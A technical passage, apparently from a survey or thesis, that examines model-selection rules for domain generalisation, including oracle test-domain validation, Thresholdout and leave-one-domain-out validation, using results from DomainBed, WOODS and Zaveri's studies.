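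Target error can be very low even when the divergence between the training and target domains is very high. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points, one for each domain, so far apart that a straight line separates them. Another straight line, learned from the training domain alone, correctly separates the two classes in both domains.

They then tested whether the bound ranks networks correctly. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two versions of the bound based on the divergence defined above had correlations of about 0.5 with target error. Without the best joint error, which nobody can calculate without target labels, the correlations fell to about 0.15. Training-domain error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the divergence made the ranking much worse. A developer in domain generalisation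 has no target inputs and so can't estimate the divergence either. The bound explains why training-domain accuracy should matter when domains are similar, but it doesn't show that the network with the highest training-domain accuracy is the right one.

### Adding discrepancy between domains to the score

Lyu and colleagues use the same validation data but measure something different. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. A good extractor should allow a low classification risk, which is the average loss on the training domains. It should also produce a low discrepancy, meaning that features and labels are distributed similarly in the training and target domains. Choosing the candidate with the lowest risk ignores discrepancy and may increase it.

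For a fixed classifier, let D(r) be the smallest discrepancy that any extractor can achieve while keeping the risk at or below r. Lyu and colleagues prove that D never increases as r increases, because allowing more risk admits more extractors. They also prove that D is convex if the measure of discrepancy is convex. They conclude that no model can minimise both risk and discrepancy at once.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. A function that never increases may be constant, in which case requiring a lower risk doesn't raise the discrepancy. If the training and target domains had identical distributions, the discrepancy would be zero for every extractor. The theorem allows for a trade-off but doesn't show that one exists in a given dataset. It also concerns discrepancy from the target domain, which the developer can't measure, so the practical rule has to use discrepancy between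 the training domains instead.

The rule selects the candidate with the lowest value of

β(1 − α) × classification risk + α × discrepancy

on the validation set. The risk is the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when a network assigns a low probability to the correct label. For the discrepancy, Lyu and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two samples, applied to the network's features. They set α to 0.2 and β to 1, and report that values of α between 0.1 and 0.3 work about equally well. Before applying the formula, they sort the models saved for each hyperparameter setting by cross-entropy and keep only those between the 5th and 50th percentiles, so that the risk is neither very low nor very high. The rule uses no target data.

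They compared it with training-domain validation on PACS, VLCS and the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, using 20 random settings for each of 12 algorithms. Each accuracy below is the mean of their published results across the algorithms.

| Dataset | Algorithms that improved | Mean accuracy, training-domain validation | Mean accuracy, combined rule | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
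| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% | 2.0 points (Mixup) | 4.4 points (C-DANN) |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% | 3.2 points (IRM) | 2.5 points (RSC) |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 5.4 points (VREx) | 0.5 points (MMD) |

These gains are too small and uneven to show that the combined rule is better. On PACS, more algorithms improved than declined, but the mean fell because the losses were larger. If each comparison were a coin toss, seven or more wins out of twelve would occur 39% of the time, and nine or more 7% of the time. The published accuracies have no standard errors, and the comparison leaves out ERM, the usual baseline. On Colored MNIST, even the best result, 15.6% for VREx, is far below the roughly 50% that guessing would achieve.

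Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that MMD may not be the best measure of discrepancy and that the best α and β probably differ between datasets, but they offer no automatic way to set them. An earlier experiment by Vedantam and colleagues suggests that this is a serious problem. They combined training-domain error with two versions of MMD, calculated using unlabelled target images. With one weighting for all datasets, the rank correlation with target error fell from 0.71 to 0.56 for one version and rose to 0.73 for the other. When they fitted the weights separately for each environment, the correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.81. Discrepancy evidently helps predict target accuracy, but they needed target labels to fit those weights.

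## The case for test-domain validation as a declared oracle

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend the oracle only as a stopgap, yet they report oracle results for every algorithm and dataset in DomainBed. These results help explain why an algorithm fails. A domain generalisation algorithm has to produce a model that works in the new domain, and someone then has to select that model without seeing the domain. A poor result after training-domain validation could come from a failure at either step. Selecting with target labels largely removes the second problem, so a poor oracle result suggests that the algorithm didn't produce a good model.

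Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) develop this argument in *WOODS* for time series such as brain recordings and videos. They suspect that creating models that generalise and identifying them is too much to attempt at once, so they propose that researchers focus on creating them first.

### What an oracle can find out

One of their synthetic datasets, Spurious-Fourier, shows the benefit. It transfers the design of Colored MNIST to one-dimensional signals, each with one low-frequency and one high-frequency component. The low frequency takes the place of colour and the high frequency that of shape, with the same probabilities of matching the label. Following DomainBed's search procedure, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues measured these target accuracies:

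| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large network outputs) | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| IRM | 10.3% | 58.8% |
| VREx | 10.4% | 63.7% |

The four algorithms look equally bad under training-domain validation, but the oracle shows that they fail for different reasons. VREx produced networks that rely partly on the high frequency, and training-domain validation did not select them, so a better selection rule could help. Spectral decoupling apparently produced no such network, at least among the 20 that the oracle considered in each search, so no selection rule could have helped. A researcher would have to change the algorithm or the range of settings instead.

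As on Colored MNIST, an algorithm can far outperform ERM under the oracle and still do little better than guessing. In two other synthetic datasets, the task is to predict whether the sum of two successive coloured digits in a video is odd or even. Under the oracle, IRM scored 52.7% and 50.6%, VREx scored 49.7% and 50.6%, and ERM scored about 30% on both.

The oracle also estimates how much a better selection rule could gain. ERM's average accuracy in DomainBed is about two points higher with the oracle than with training-domain validation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz interpret as room for improvement in selection rules. The estimate is rough because a rule without target labels may be unable to achieve the whole gain.

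Comparing algorithms by their oracle results is more questionable, even if every algorithm gets the same access. Suppose two algorithms both average 70% target accuracy across their settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point for one and 4 points for the other. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 20 settings will average about 71.9% for the first and 77.5% for the second. A developer choosing without useful information would average 70% with either. The oracle therefore favours algorithms whose results depend heavily on tuning, which are harder to use without target labels.

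### DomainBed's conditions

Researchers have to label oracle results and compare them only with other oracle results. They also have to limit access to the target domain, because an experimenter with unrestricted access could train on the target labels, and the result would measure ordinary supervised learning.

DomainBed therefore allows only one measurement on the target domain per hyperparameter setting, taken on the final network. It doesn't allow measurements on earlier checkpoints (versions of the network saved during training), so the experimenter can't use target labels to decide when to stop training.

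This restriction can make oracle results pessimistic. Saving the network every 300 steps in a 5,000-step run gives about 17 checkpoints, or about 340 across 20 settings, but the oracle considers only the final one from each setting. If one setting reaches 70% target accuracy after 1,500 steps but falls to 62% by the end, while another ends at 65%, the oracle chooses the second. Training-domain validation can choose any checkpoint, so it might select the one with 70% accuracy. An oracle result is therefore not a strict upper bound on what a target-blind rule can achieve.

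Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz abandoned a limit on the number of target images because of the variance it introduced, and a calculation for the sketches in PACS shows why. Suppose that two networks differ on 10% of the images and that one is truly 3 points more accurate. On the 786 sketches in DomainBed's validation part, the worse network would score higher less than 1% of the time. On 100 sketches, an experimenter who settled ties with a coin toss would choose the worse network about one time in six. Comparing 20 candidates would create more opportunities for such mistakes.

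A limit on queries also doesn't account for what the experimenter already knows about the test domain. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues warn that a researcher may set a narrow search range around hyperparameter values known to work on a particular test domain. The random search then starts with information from that domain, even if the software counts every query correctly. They recommend ranges wide enough to include all the useful values of a hyperparameter.

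### The reusable holdout

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another possible way to control the oracle, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A holdout set is a sample that an analyst sets aside for validation. Its scores are reliable if the analyst fixes the list of candidates in advance and corrects for how many there are. But analysts often use the scores to design new candidates. These candidates then depend on the holdout set, so their scores on it can be much too high.

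The method, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. The program checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If they don't, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures are close.
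4. If they do, the program returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics about a dataset while revealing very little about any single record. An analyst who learns almost nothing about individual holdout examples can't fit a model to their peculiarities.

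Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a classifier. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes, the classifier's accuracy on that set was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When the analyst accessed the holdout set through Thresholdout instead, the classifier did not overfit it, and the reported accuracy was valid to within the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier.

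A longer companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), proves that the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number failing the check in step 2 grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the theorem are very large. For 20 candidates, at most one failure, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, its formula requires about 4.5 million holdout examples. The experiment shows that far fewer can be enough in practice, but the 10,000 it used is still many more than the 786 sketches available in DomainBed.

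Distribution shift causes another problem. The proof assumes that the holdout examples are a random sample from the distribution of interest, here the target domain, but the training set can come from anywhere, so a researcher could compare accuracy on the training domains with accuracy on the target. On PACS, where Zaveri found an average shift gap of about 21 points, nearly every candidate would fail a 4-point check and use up some of the budget. For a search over 20 settings, the budget would need to be close to 20, and the method would do little more than add noise to each target score.

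Even a perfect reusable holdout would control only selection noise, not access gain. It gives the analyst reliable estimates of target accuracy, which a developer in domain generalisation does not have. On Colored MNIST, an experimenter who knew the exact target accuracies of the colour and shape models would have no selection noise but would still get the full access gain.

The method is better suited to a benchmark that many research groups use for years. DomainBed's final test images are fresh for a single search, but not after other researchers have designed new algorithms in response to the results.

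### Early stopping in WOODS

DomainBed's rule of using only the last checkpoint works badly if that checkpoint is a poor one. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues point out that experimenters working with real datasets often don't know how many steps a setting needs. They usually train past the point of overfitting and then go back to the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The final network is then worse than an earlier one on both the training domains and the target, so its target accuracy is a poor measure of the algorithm.

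They therefore introduced *oracle train-domain validation*. From each training run, the experimenter picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The experimenter then measures the target accuracy of these checkpoints and keeps the best one. This takes the same number of target queries as DomainBed's oracle.

They kept the last-checkpoint rule for their synthetic datasets because of shortcuts, easily learned cues that predict the label only in the training domains. Networks learn these cues early in training, when the networks' accuracy is high on the training domains and low on the target. Stopping by training-domain accuracy would favour these early checkpoints and could hide what the algorithm achieves later. The right oracle therefore depends on the kind of shift, which researchers can know for a synthetic dataset but usually have to guess for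 a real one.

The variant also makes the gain over training-domain validation easier to interpret. In DomainBed, the oracle benefits from target labels but loses early stopping, so the difference between the two rules combines both effects. The variant uses training-domain data to determine when to stop each run, and target labels only to choose between runs.

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues applied the variant to nine algorithms on five real datasets: two of sleep recordings, one of brain signals during imagined movements, one of sign language videos and one of motion data from phones and watches. The oracle gave higher target accuracy than training-domain validation in 39 of the 45 combinations and lower accuracy in the other six. On the sign language videos, for example, IRM scored 43.6% with the oracle and 45.0% with training-domain validation. Each target domain in that dataset contains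 640 videos. If validation used a fifth of them, as in DomainBed, each validation score came from 128 videos and had a standard error of about 4 points, which is enough to make an oracle choose badly.

The selection rule also changed the order of some algorithms. Averaged over the five datasets, spectral decoupling scored 66.2% and ERM 66.4% with training-domain validation. With the oracle, spectral decoupling scored 68.8% and ERM 68.3%. Neither difference is large enough to show which algorithm is better, but a paper that reported only the oracle results would have ranked spectral decoupling above ERM.

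### Group labels as a partial oracle

Some researchers who study subpopulation shift, where only the proportions of the groups change, use a weaker kind of oracle without calling it one. A common example of such a shift involves a classifier for cows and camels that relies on the background, because most cows in its training data stand on grass and most camels on sand. The aim is high accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, such as cows on sand.

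Suppose that 95% of the cows in the validation set are on grass and 5% are on sand. Model A is right about 99% of the cows on grass and 40% of those on sand, while model B is right about 94% and 80%. On average, A scores 96.1% and B scores 93.3%, so a developer who validates by average accuracy selects A. A developer who knows the background of each validation image can see that B is much better on the worst group. With these group labels, as with labels from a target domain, the developer can measure accuracy on the distribution that the final test will use.

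Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared specialised methods with simply balancing classes and groups by discarding or reweighting examples. Balancing did about as well as the best methods. They also found that access to group information matters much more for choosing a model than for training it. A method that ignores group labels in training but uses them to tune its hyperparameters still relies on them where they help most, so it would be misleading to say that it needs no group labels.

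Whether such tuning is legitimate depends on what labels the user will have. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues treat worst-group validation as an ordinary rule for subpopulation shift, because nothing restricts access to the groups. This is reasonable for a developer who can label the groups in a validation set. Yu and colleagues call it an oracle, which is right for a method meant for users without group labels. It is a partial oracle, because it provides information about groups that already occur in the training data but no examples from an unseen domain.

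Group labels don't always lead to a better choice, either. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also selected models for recognising emotions in conversations, with 11 groups defined by how a speaker's emotion changes from one utterance to the next. Selecting by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy improved the final worst-group result for only two of six algorithms. ERM's result fell from 57.7% to 56.3%. One likely reason is that ten of the 11 groups have only about 215 validation utterances between them, or about 20 each. At that size, each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points, and the lowest is mostly luck. Worst-group validation needs enough examples in each group to be useful, just as an oracle needs enough target images.

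### Oracle results in a recent paper

Researchers still use test-domain validation for their main results. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose POGM in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*. The algorithm trains a copy of the network on each domain, then combines the resulting updates into one that suits all the domains while staying close to their average. In the paper's main comparison, which uses test-domain validation on DomainBed's seven datasets, POGM averages 71.7% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for Fishr, the next best algorithm, and 68.7% for ERM.

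Do and colleagues state in the results section that these figures come from test-domain validation, as DomainBed's conditions require. They don't repeat this in the abstract or the conclusion, where they describe the results as competitive. Their ERM figures are identical to DomainBed's oracle results, so both algorithms had access to the test domain in that comparison.

It is less clear that all 17 competing algorithms had the same access. Two of them, EQRM and Mixstyle, score 53.4% and 54.4% on Colored MNIST, whereas all fourteen algorithms in DomainBed score at least 57.0% there with the oracle. On Terra Incognita they score 47.8% and 44.0%, close to ERM's 46.1% with training-domain validation and well below its 53.0% with the oracle. The two algorithms may do badly on these datasets, but we would also expect these scores if they came from experiments without target access.

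In other experiments, Do and colleagues varied one setting of POGM at a time and reported the results under both selection rules. One of these settings limits how far the combined update may move from the average. The version with the highest oracle average in these experiments compares with DomainBed's ERM as follows:

| Selection rule | POGM | ERM | POGM's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 70.7% | 68.7% | 2.0 |
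| Training-domain validation | 66.7% | 66.6% | 0.1 |

The comparison is approximate because different groups trained the two algorithms, but it suggests that most of POGM's lead comes from networks that a developer without target labels would not have selected. The oracle results are evidence that POGM can produce better networks than ERM, but they don't show that a developer using training-domain validation would gain anything by switching from ERM to POGM.

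## The case for validating on a simulated shift

A developer without target labels can still simulate the move to a new domain. If the training data come from several hospitals, the developer can keep one hospital out of training and test every candidate on its patients. Supporters of this approach argue that the chosen model will have to work under a shift, so the developer should compare candidates under one. If a candidate relies on the markings of the training hospitals' scanners, the developer can detect this with images from another hospital, but not with held-out images from the training hospitals, which carry the same markings.

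Validating on a simulated shift helps only if that shift resembles the real one. A model that copes with the change from photographs to cartoons may still fail on sketches. Developers can create the simulated shift using the training domains, a labelled domain kept for validation, another dataset or synthetic images.

### Leaving out one training domain at a time

In leave-one-domain-out validation with K training domains, let Aₖ(c) be the accuracy on domain k of a network trained with setting c on the other K − 1 domains. The score of setting c is

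score(c) = (A₁(c) + … + A_K(c)) / K

Every domain counts equally, however many images it contains.

The rule assumes that all domains are draws from one population and is meant to maximize expected accuracy over that population. Each training domain is therefore a single observation, so a developer with three domains has only three measurements of how well a setting works on a new domain, even if each measurement uses thousands of images.

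Suppose that one setting is better than another by 1 point on average over the population, and that the difference is normally distributed across domains with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worse setting will then look better on average over three domains 28% of the time. With nine domains this happens 16% of the time, and with 100 it almost never does. A developer who knew the population average exactly would still pick the worse setting for 37% of new domains. The rule is therefore better suited to a company that will install its model in many hospitals than to a hospital that only needs it to work there.

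The assumption of a common population is easier to accept for some data than for others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including one of photographs from 323 camera traps and another of product reviews by 2,586 users. New cameras and users plausibly come from the same populations as the existing ones. It is much less clear what population the four styles in PACS could be a sample of, and holding one out leaves only three.

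Leaving out a domain also reduces the training data. If the domains are equally large, each scored network loses half of its data when K is 2, a third when K is 3 and a ninth when K is 9. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) decided against the rule in *OoD-Bench*, a comparison of 16 algorithms, because of this loss and the extra training runs.

### How the rule did in DomainBed

ERM's average in DomainBed is 3.4 points lower with leave-one-domain-out validation than with training-domain validation, but the gap is very uneven across the seven datasets:

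| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | ERM, leave-one-domain-out | Difference, in points | Mean difference for all 14 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 36.7% | −14.8 | −14.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.2% | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.0% | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 65.7% | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 41.4% | −4.7 | −2.6 |
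| DomainNet | 40.9% | 40.6% | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Colored MNIST alone accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points, because its 14.8-point difference is averaged over seven datasets. Terra Incognita adds 0.7 and PACS 0.4. On Terra Incognita, most of ERM's drop in accuracy comes from the camera at location 100, where accuracy falls from 49.8% to 34.4%. The standard errors are 4.4 and 5.6 points, so much of that difference could be chance. Three algorithms do better on this dataset with leave-one-domain-out validation, one of them (MMD) by 4.3 points.

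PACS is better evidence against the rule, because all fourteen algorithms do worse there with leave-one-domain-out validation than with training-domain validation. But the gap may depend on how many hyperparameter settings are tried. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 settings for ERM instead of 20, its accuracy with leave-one-domain-out validation rose from 83.0% to 84.4%. Its accuracy with training-domain validation hardly changed, so the gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8.

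The averages also hide a few very bad choices. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, VREx scores 98.7% with training-domain validation and 74.0% (standard error 20.1 points) with leave-one-domain-out validation. Two repeats near 99% and one near 25% would produce that mean and standard error. The rule as defined does not guard against this, because the developer retrains the winning setting on all the training domains and does not validate the new network. Checking the new network on held-out images from those domains would be an easy addition.

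### Why guessing wins on Colored MNIST

ERM's 36.7% on Colored MNIST is worse than guessing, which gives about 50%. The dataset's known probabilities explain why. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases in the three domains, while shape is right 75% of the time in all of them. If the 90% domain is the target, leave-one-domain-out validation proceeds as follows:

1. The developer leaves out the 10% domain and trains on the 80% domain alone. Colour is the better cue there, so the network learns it. On the domain left out, it is right 10% of the time.
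2. The developer leaves out the 80% domain and trains on the 10% domain alone. The opposite of what colour suggests is right 90% of the time there, so the network learns the reversed cue. On the domain left out, it is right 20% of the time.
3. The average is 15%. A network that has learned nothing scores about 50% on both domains, so it wins.

The same calculation for each target domain matches ERM's measured accuracy closely:

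| Colour agreement in the target | Colour agreement in the training domains | Score of a setting that learns colour | Score of guessing | ERM's measured target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 15% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 10% | 50% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 85% | 50% | 10.0% |

When the 90% or the 80% domain is the target, the simulated shift correctly identifies the networks that rely on colour. But ERM produces no better network to select, because only one domain is left to train on and colour is the best cue available. Under training-domain validation, ERM trains on both domains and learns shape instead. The networks selected at 50% were probably saved near the start of training.

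Algorithms designed to find stable cues have the same problem. VREx penalises differences between training domains, so it has nothing to penalise when it trains on only one. Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset where holding out a domain for validation leaves just one for training, since the others start with at least three training domains. The 2.1 points on Colored MNIST are therefore poor evidence about the rule's value when more domains are available.

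When the reversed domain is the target, the developer cannot learn from either of the domains left out for validation that the correlation can reverse, and all the algorithms except IRM score about 10%. IRM averages 23.1% with a standard error of 10.7 points, which would be consistent with one repeat near 50% and two near 10%.

### A domain reserved for validation

A developer who has enough labelled domains can set one aside and use it only for selection. Each setting then needs one training run, and the developer can keep the network that scored best, but the networks have one fewer domain to train on. Ye and colleagues call this rule OoD ("out of distribution") validation. It relies on the assumption that models which generalise well to the validation domain also generalise well to the target.

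They used it for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals that comes with its own validation domain in WILDS, and for NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. Their version of NICO links the object to the background. In the training domains, most animals are in forests or on grass and most vehicles are on snow or beaches. In the target domain, this relation is mostly reversed, and in the validation domain every combination is equally common. The numbers of images in each group determine how often a classifier that looked only at the background would be right:

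| Domain | Images | Accuracy from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 1,640 | 97.6% |
| Second training domain | 1,640 | 95.1% |
| Validation domain | 400 | 50% |
| Target domain | 400 | 10% |

A classifier that was 90% accurate on every background would score lower than the background classifier under training-domain validation but much higher on the validation domain.

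Less extreme candidates are harder to rank. Suppose that model P correctly classifies 99% of images with the usual background and 70% of those with the unusual one, while model Q correctly classifies 88% and 80%. On the balanced validation domain, P scores 84.5% and Q scores 84.0%. On the target, where nine images in ten have the unusual background, P scores 72.9% and Q scores 80.8%. P's lead is only half a point on the validation domain, compared with about 10 points on the training domains, but P still ranks first. With 400 validation images, each score also has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the ranking would depend largely on chance. A validation domain that lies between the training domains and the target reduces the bias of training-domain validation but doesn't remove it.

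Ye and colleagues used one selection rule for each dataset, so their results don't show whether the validation domain led to better choices. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared it directly with training-domain validation. They trained eight algorithms on two kinds of medical data:

- *Intensive care records* of 30,680 patients in the United States. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. Hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast supplied the training data, hospitals with no recorded region served for validation, and the South was the target.
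- *Chest X-rays* from four public collections, with two for training, one for validation and one, the only collection from outside the United States, as the target.

For each algorithm they drew ten hyperparameter settings, chose one under each rule, and repeated the procedure five times. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

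On the unmodified data, the reserved domain did not help. ERM's AUROC was slightly lower with it in all three tasks (0.871 versus 0.879 on the intensive care records, 0.845 versus 0.862 for eight findings on X-rays, and 0.697 versus 0.718 for pneumonia alone). Across all the algorithms and tasks, using the reserved domain gave better results in five of 24 comparisons. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeats. The intensive care comparison is also a weak test, because ERM did about as well in the South as models trained on southern data, so there was little shift. The validation group contained 1,846 patients, of whom about 234 died. With that sample, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.87 is roughly 0.015, which is larger than nearly all the differences between the two rules on these records.

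Zhang and colleagues then added an artificial shift to the intensive care records by giving the models an extra feature that matched the outcome in most training cases but only 50% of validation cases and 10% of target cases. This feature had the same role as colour in Colored MNIST.

| How often the feature matched the outcome in the three training regions | ERM, training-domain validation | ERM, reserved domain |
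|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90% and 80% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 80%, 70% and 60% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 60%, 50% and 40% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

When the misleading feature was most strongly correlated with the label in training, selecting models on the reserved domain raised AUROC for all eight algorithms, by 0.33 on average. For ERM, it recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to the misleading feature. When the correlation was weaker, the choice of selection rule made almost no difference to ERM.

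A large gain doesn't always mean a useful model. In another experiment, patients' recorded weight was altered so that it was misleadingly linked to the outcome. In the version where ERM did worst, validating on the reserved domain raised its AUROC from 0.209 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues expected these gains because they had set the misleading correlation in the validation domain to a level between those in the training domains and the target. The rule uses no target data, but they knew what the target would look like when they built the validation domain. A real developer might know that one hospital is more like the target than the others, and then reserving it makes sense. Without such knowledge, a reserved domain is a single draw from the population, which is a weak basis for choosing a model.

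### Other datasets and synthetic images

The simulated shift can also come from outside the task. Krueger and colleagues (2020) propose tuning hyperparameters on an external dataset, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare to leave-one-domain-out validation with a whole dataset left out. The model can then train on all the training domains, and one hyperparameter search can serve several tasks.

Hyperparameters that work well on the external dataset may not work well on the task. IRM needed a penalty weight of about 91,000 to do well on Colored MNIST, and there is no reason to expect that a search on drawings and photographs would find a similar value. The best learning rate may also depend on the number of images and classes. The rule therefore requires an external dataset that resembles the task in size and labels as well as in shift.

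A developer can instead make validation data from the images already at hand. Zaveri reports that Lu and colleagues (2023) do this with an approach based on Mixup, which blends training examples. A blend of a photograph and a cartoon belongs to neither domain, so it tests a network on something new without using up any labelled data. But plain blending only produces images between the training domains. If colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, it will mostly match in the blends too, and validating on them will favour the colour model just as validating on ordinary images does.

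### Zaveri's preliminary study

Zaveri tested simulated shifts in two studies. The first compared two criteria on PACS and the product reviews. One was ordinary training-domain validation (pooled validation). The other left out each of the three training domains in turn and scored a setting by

½ × (mean accuracy on the domains left out) + ½ × (lowest accuracy on any of them)

The second half of the formula penalises settings that fail badly on one domain. For each criterion, he ran a random search and a particle swarm search, in which ten points move through the space of hyperparameters towards the best settings that they and their neighbours have found. He repeated everything ten times.

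With the swarm search, validating on the simulated shift lowered target accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS (95% interval from −1.03 to +0.83) and did better in five of the ten repeats. On the reviews, it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points (interval from −0.65 to −0.05) and did worse in nine of the ten. It also did slightly worse on both datasets with random search.

The two criteria err in opposite directions as forecasts of target accuracy:

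| Dataset and criterion | Score of the chosen setting | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, pooled validation | 94.4% | 73.5% |
| PACS, domains left out | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| Reviews, pooled validation | 87.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviews, domains left out | 79.5% | 82.7% |

The simulated shift gives the more accurate forecast of accuracy in a new domain on both datasets, and when it is wrong, its forecast is too low. This is partly because it gives extra weight to the lowest accuracy, and presumably also because the models are trained on two domains instead of three. It didn't lead to better choices of model, but its scores may still be useful to a developer who wants to know roughly how well a model will do in a new domain.

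After seeing the results, Zaveri tried giving the lowest accuracy half as much weight. On PACS, this version beat pooled validation by 0.31 points on average, but it won only four of the ten repeats, and most of the gain came from sketches. On the reviews, it lost by 0.41 points.

### A fixed rule on 14 new targets

In the second study, all selection rules chose from the same 64 settings, spread evenly over six hyperparameters. Zaveri had tested every setting on the target domains of VLCS and Office-Home, so for those datasets he could calculate the regret of three scores and the rank correlation of each with target accuracy.

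| Score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret over both datasets, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation accuracy | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.94 |
| Mean accuracy on domains left out | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.06 |
| The same mean minus its standard deviation across domains | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.16 |

Both scores based on a simulated shift ranked the settings better than pooled validation did on Office-Home, but worse on VLCS. The last score has the lowest average correlation, yet its regret is much lower than that of the mean alone. Rank correlation covers all 64 settings, including many poor ones that are easy to identify, while regret depends only on the setting ranked first. A score can therefore rank the settings well overall and still fail to put the best one first.

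These results suggested combining the two approaches. The rule that Zaveri settled on keeps the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy, which removes the clearly bad ones. Among these it picks the setting with the highest value of

(mean accuracy on the domains left out) − (standard deviation of accuracy across those domains)

so it favours settings that do well and about equally well on every domain. He averaged both scores over three training seeds. He fixed the rule before training anything on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, then compared its choices with those of pooled validation, training each chosen setting five times.

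| Dataset | Targets | Better than pooled validation | Worse | Mean effect, in points | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.44 | +2.73 | −0.66 |
| SVIRO | 10 | 3 | 7 | −0.25 | +2.55 | −4.27 |

The mean effect is +0.097 points when each dataset has equal weight, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better on five targets and worse on nine, but five or fewer wins would occur 21% of the time if each target were a coin toss, so the count doesn't show that the rule does harm. If each of the 14 targets has equal weight instead, the mean effect is about −0.05 points. On Terra Incognita, the whole gain comes from one camera, and the other three average a loss of 0.32 points.

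In all 14 cases, the rule chose a setting that scored better under the simulated shift than the one pooled validation chose, but in nine of them that setting was less accurate on the real target. Missing training data probably can't explain all of this. On SVIRO, each scored network still trained on eight of the nine training domains, and the rule averaged over nine simulated shifts, but it did worse than pooled validation on seven of the ten targets. However, pooled validation already gave at least 95% accuracy on seven of the ten SVIRO targets, which left little room for improvement on those.

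Random variation between training runs also makes the comparison less certain. For 11 of the 14 targets, the rule's choice beat pooled validation's choice with some of the five seeds and lost with others.

Zaveri then tried to improve the rule, but shortening its list did not help. Across all four datasets, keeping only the top 2, 4 or 8 settings from the pooled validation list did 0.2 to 0.4 points worse on average than pooled validation, while keeping 16 did 0.09 points better. A shorter list had looked promising because the settings the rule had chosen from ranks 2 to 8 won on five targets and lost on three, while those from ranks 9 to 16 lost on all six. He tried nine alternatives to pooled validation in total, and none met the criteria he had set for further testing.

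He also tested whether a developer could use other datasets to choose a selection rule. For each of the four datasets, he applied the rule that had worked best on the other three. This lost 0.43 points on average, mostly because of a 1.86-point loss on VLCS. Krueger and colleagues would transfer hyperparameters rather than a selection rule, but the experiment shows how unreliable a choice based on a few other datasets can be.

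The simulated shift also took a lot of computation. Pooled validation took 2,688 training runs for the 14 targets. The leave-one-domain-out scores took another 4,896, even though the rule calculated them for only a quarter of the 64 settings; calculating them for all 64 would have taken 19,584. Zaveri did not test whether pooled validation would have gained more from the same extra computation, for example by comparing more settings.

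The result covers a narrow range of conditions. Every network was a partly frozen ResNet-18 trained for 200 updates, and balanced accuracy on Terra Incognita was only between 20% and 31%. Longer training or a different network could change which settings do well and how useful a simulated shift is for finding them. The interval includes an average gain of nearly a point, which would matter to many developers, so the study doesn't show that the two rules are equally good.

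## The case for using unlabelled data from the target domain

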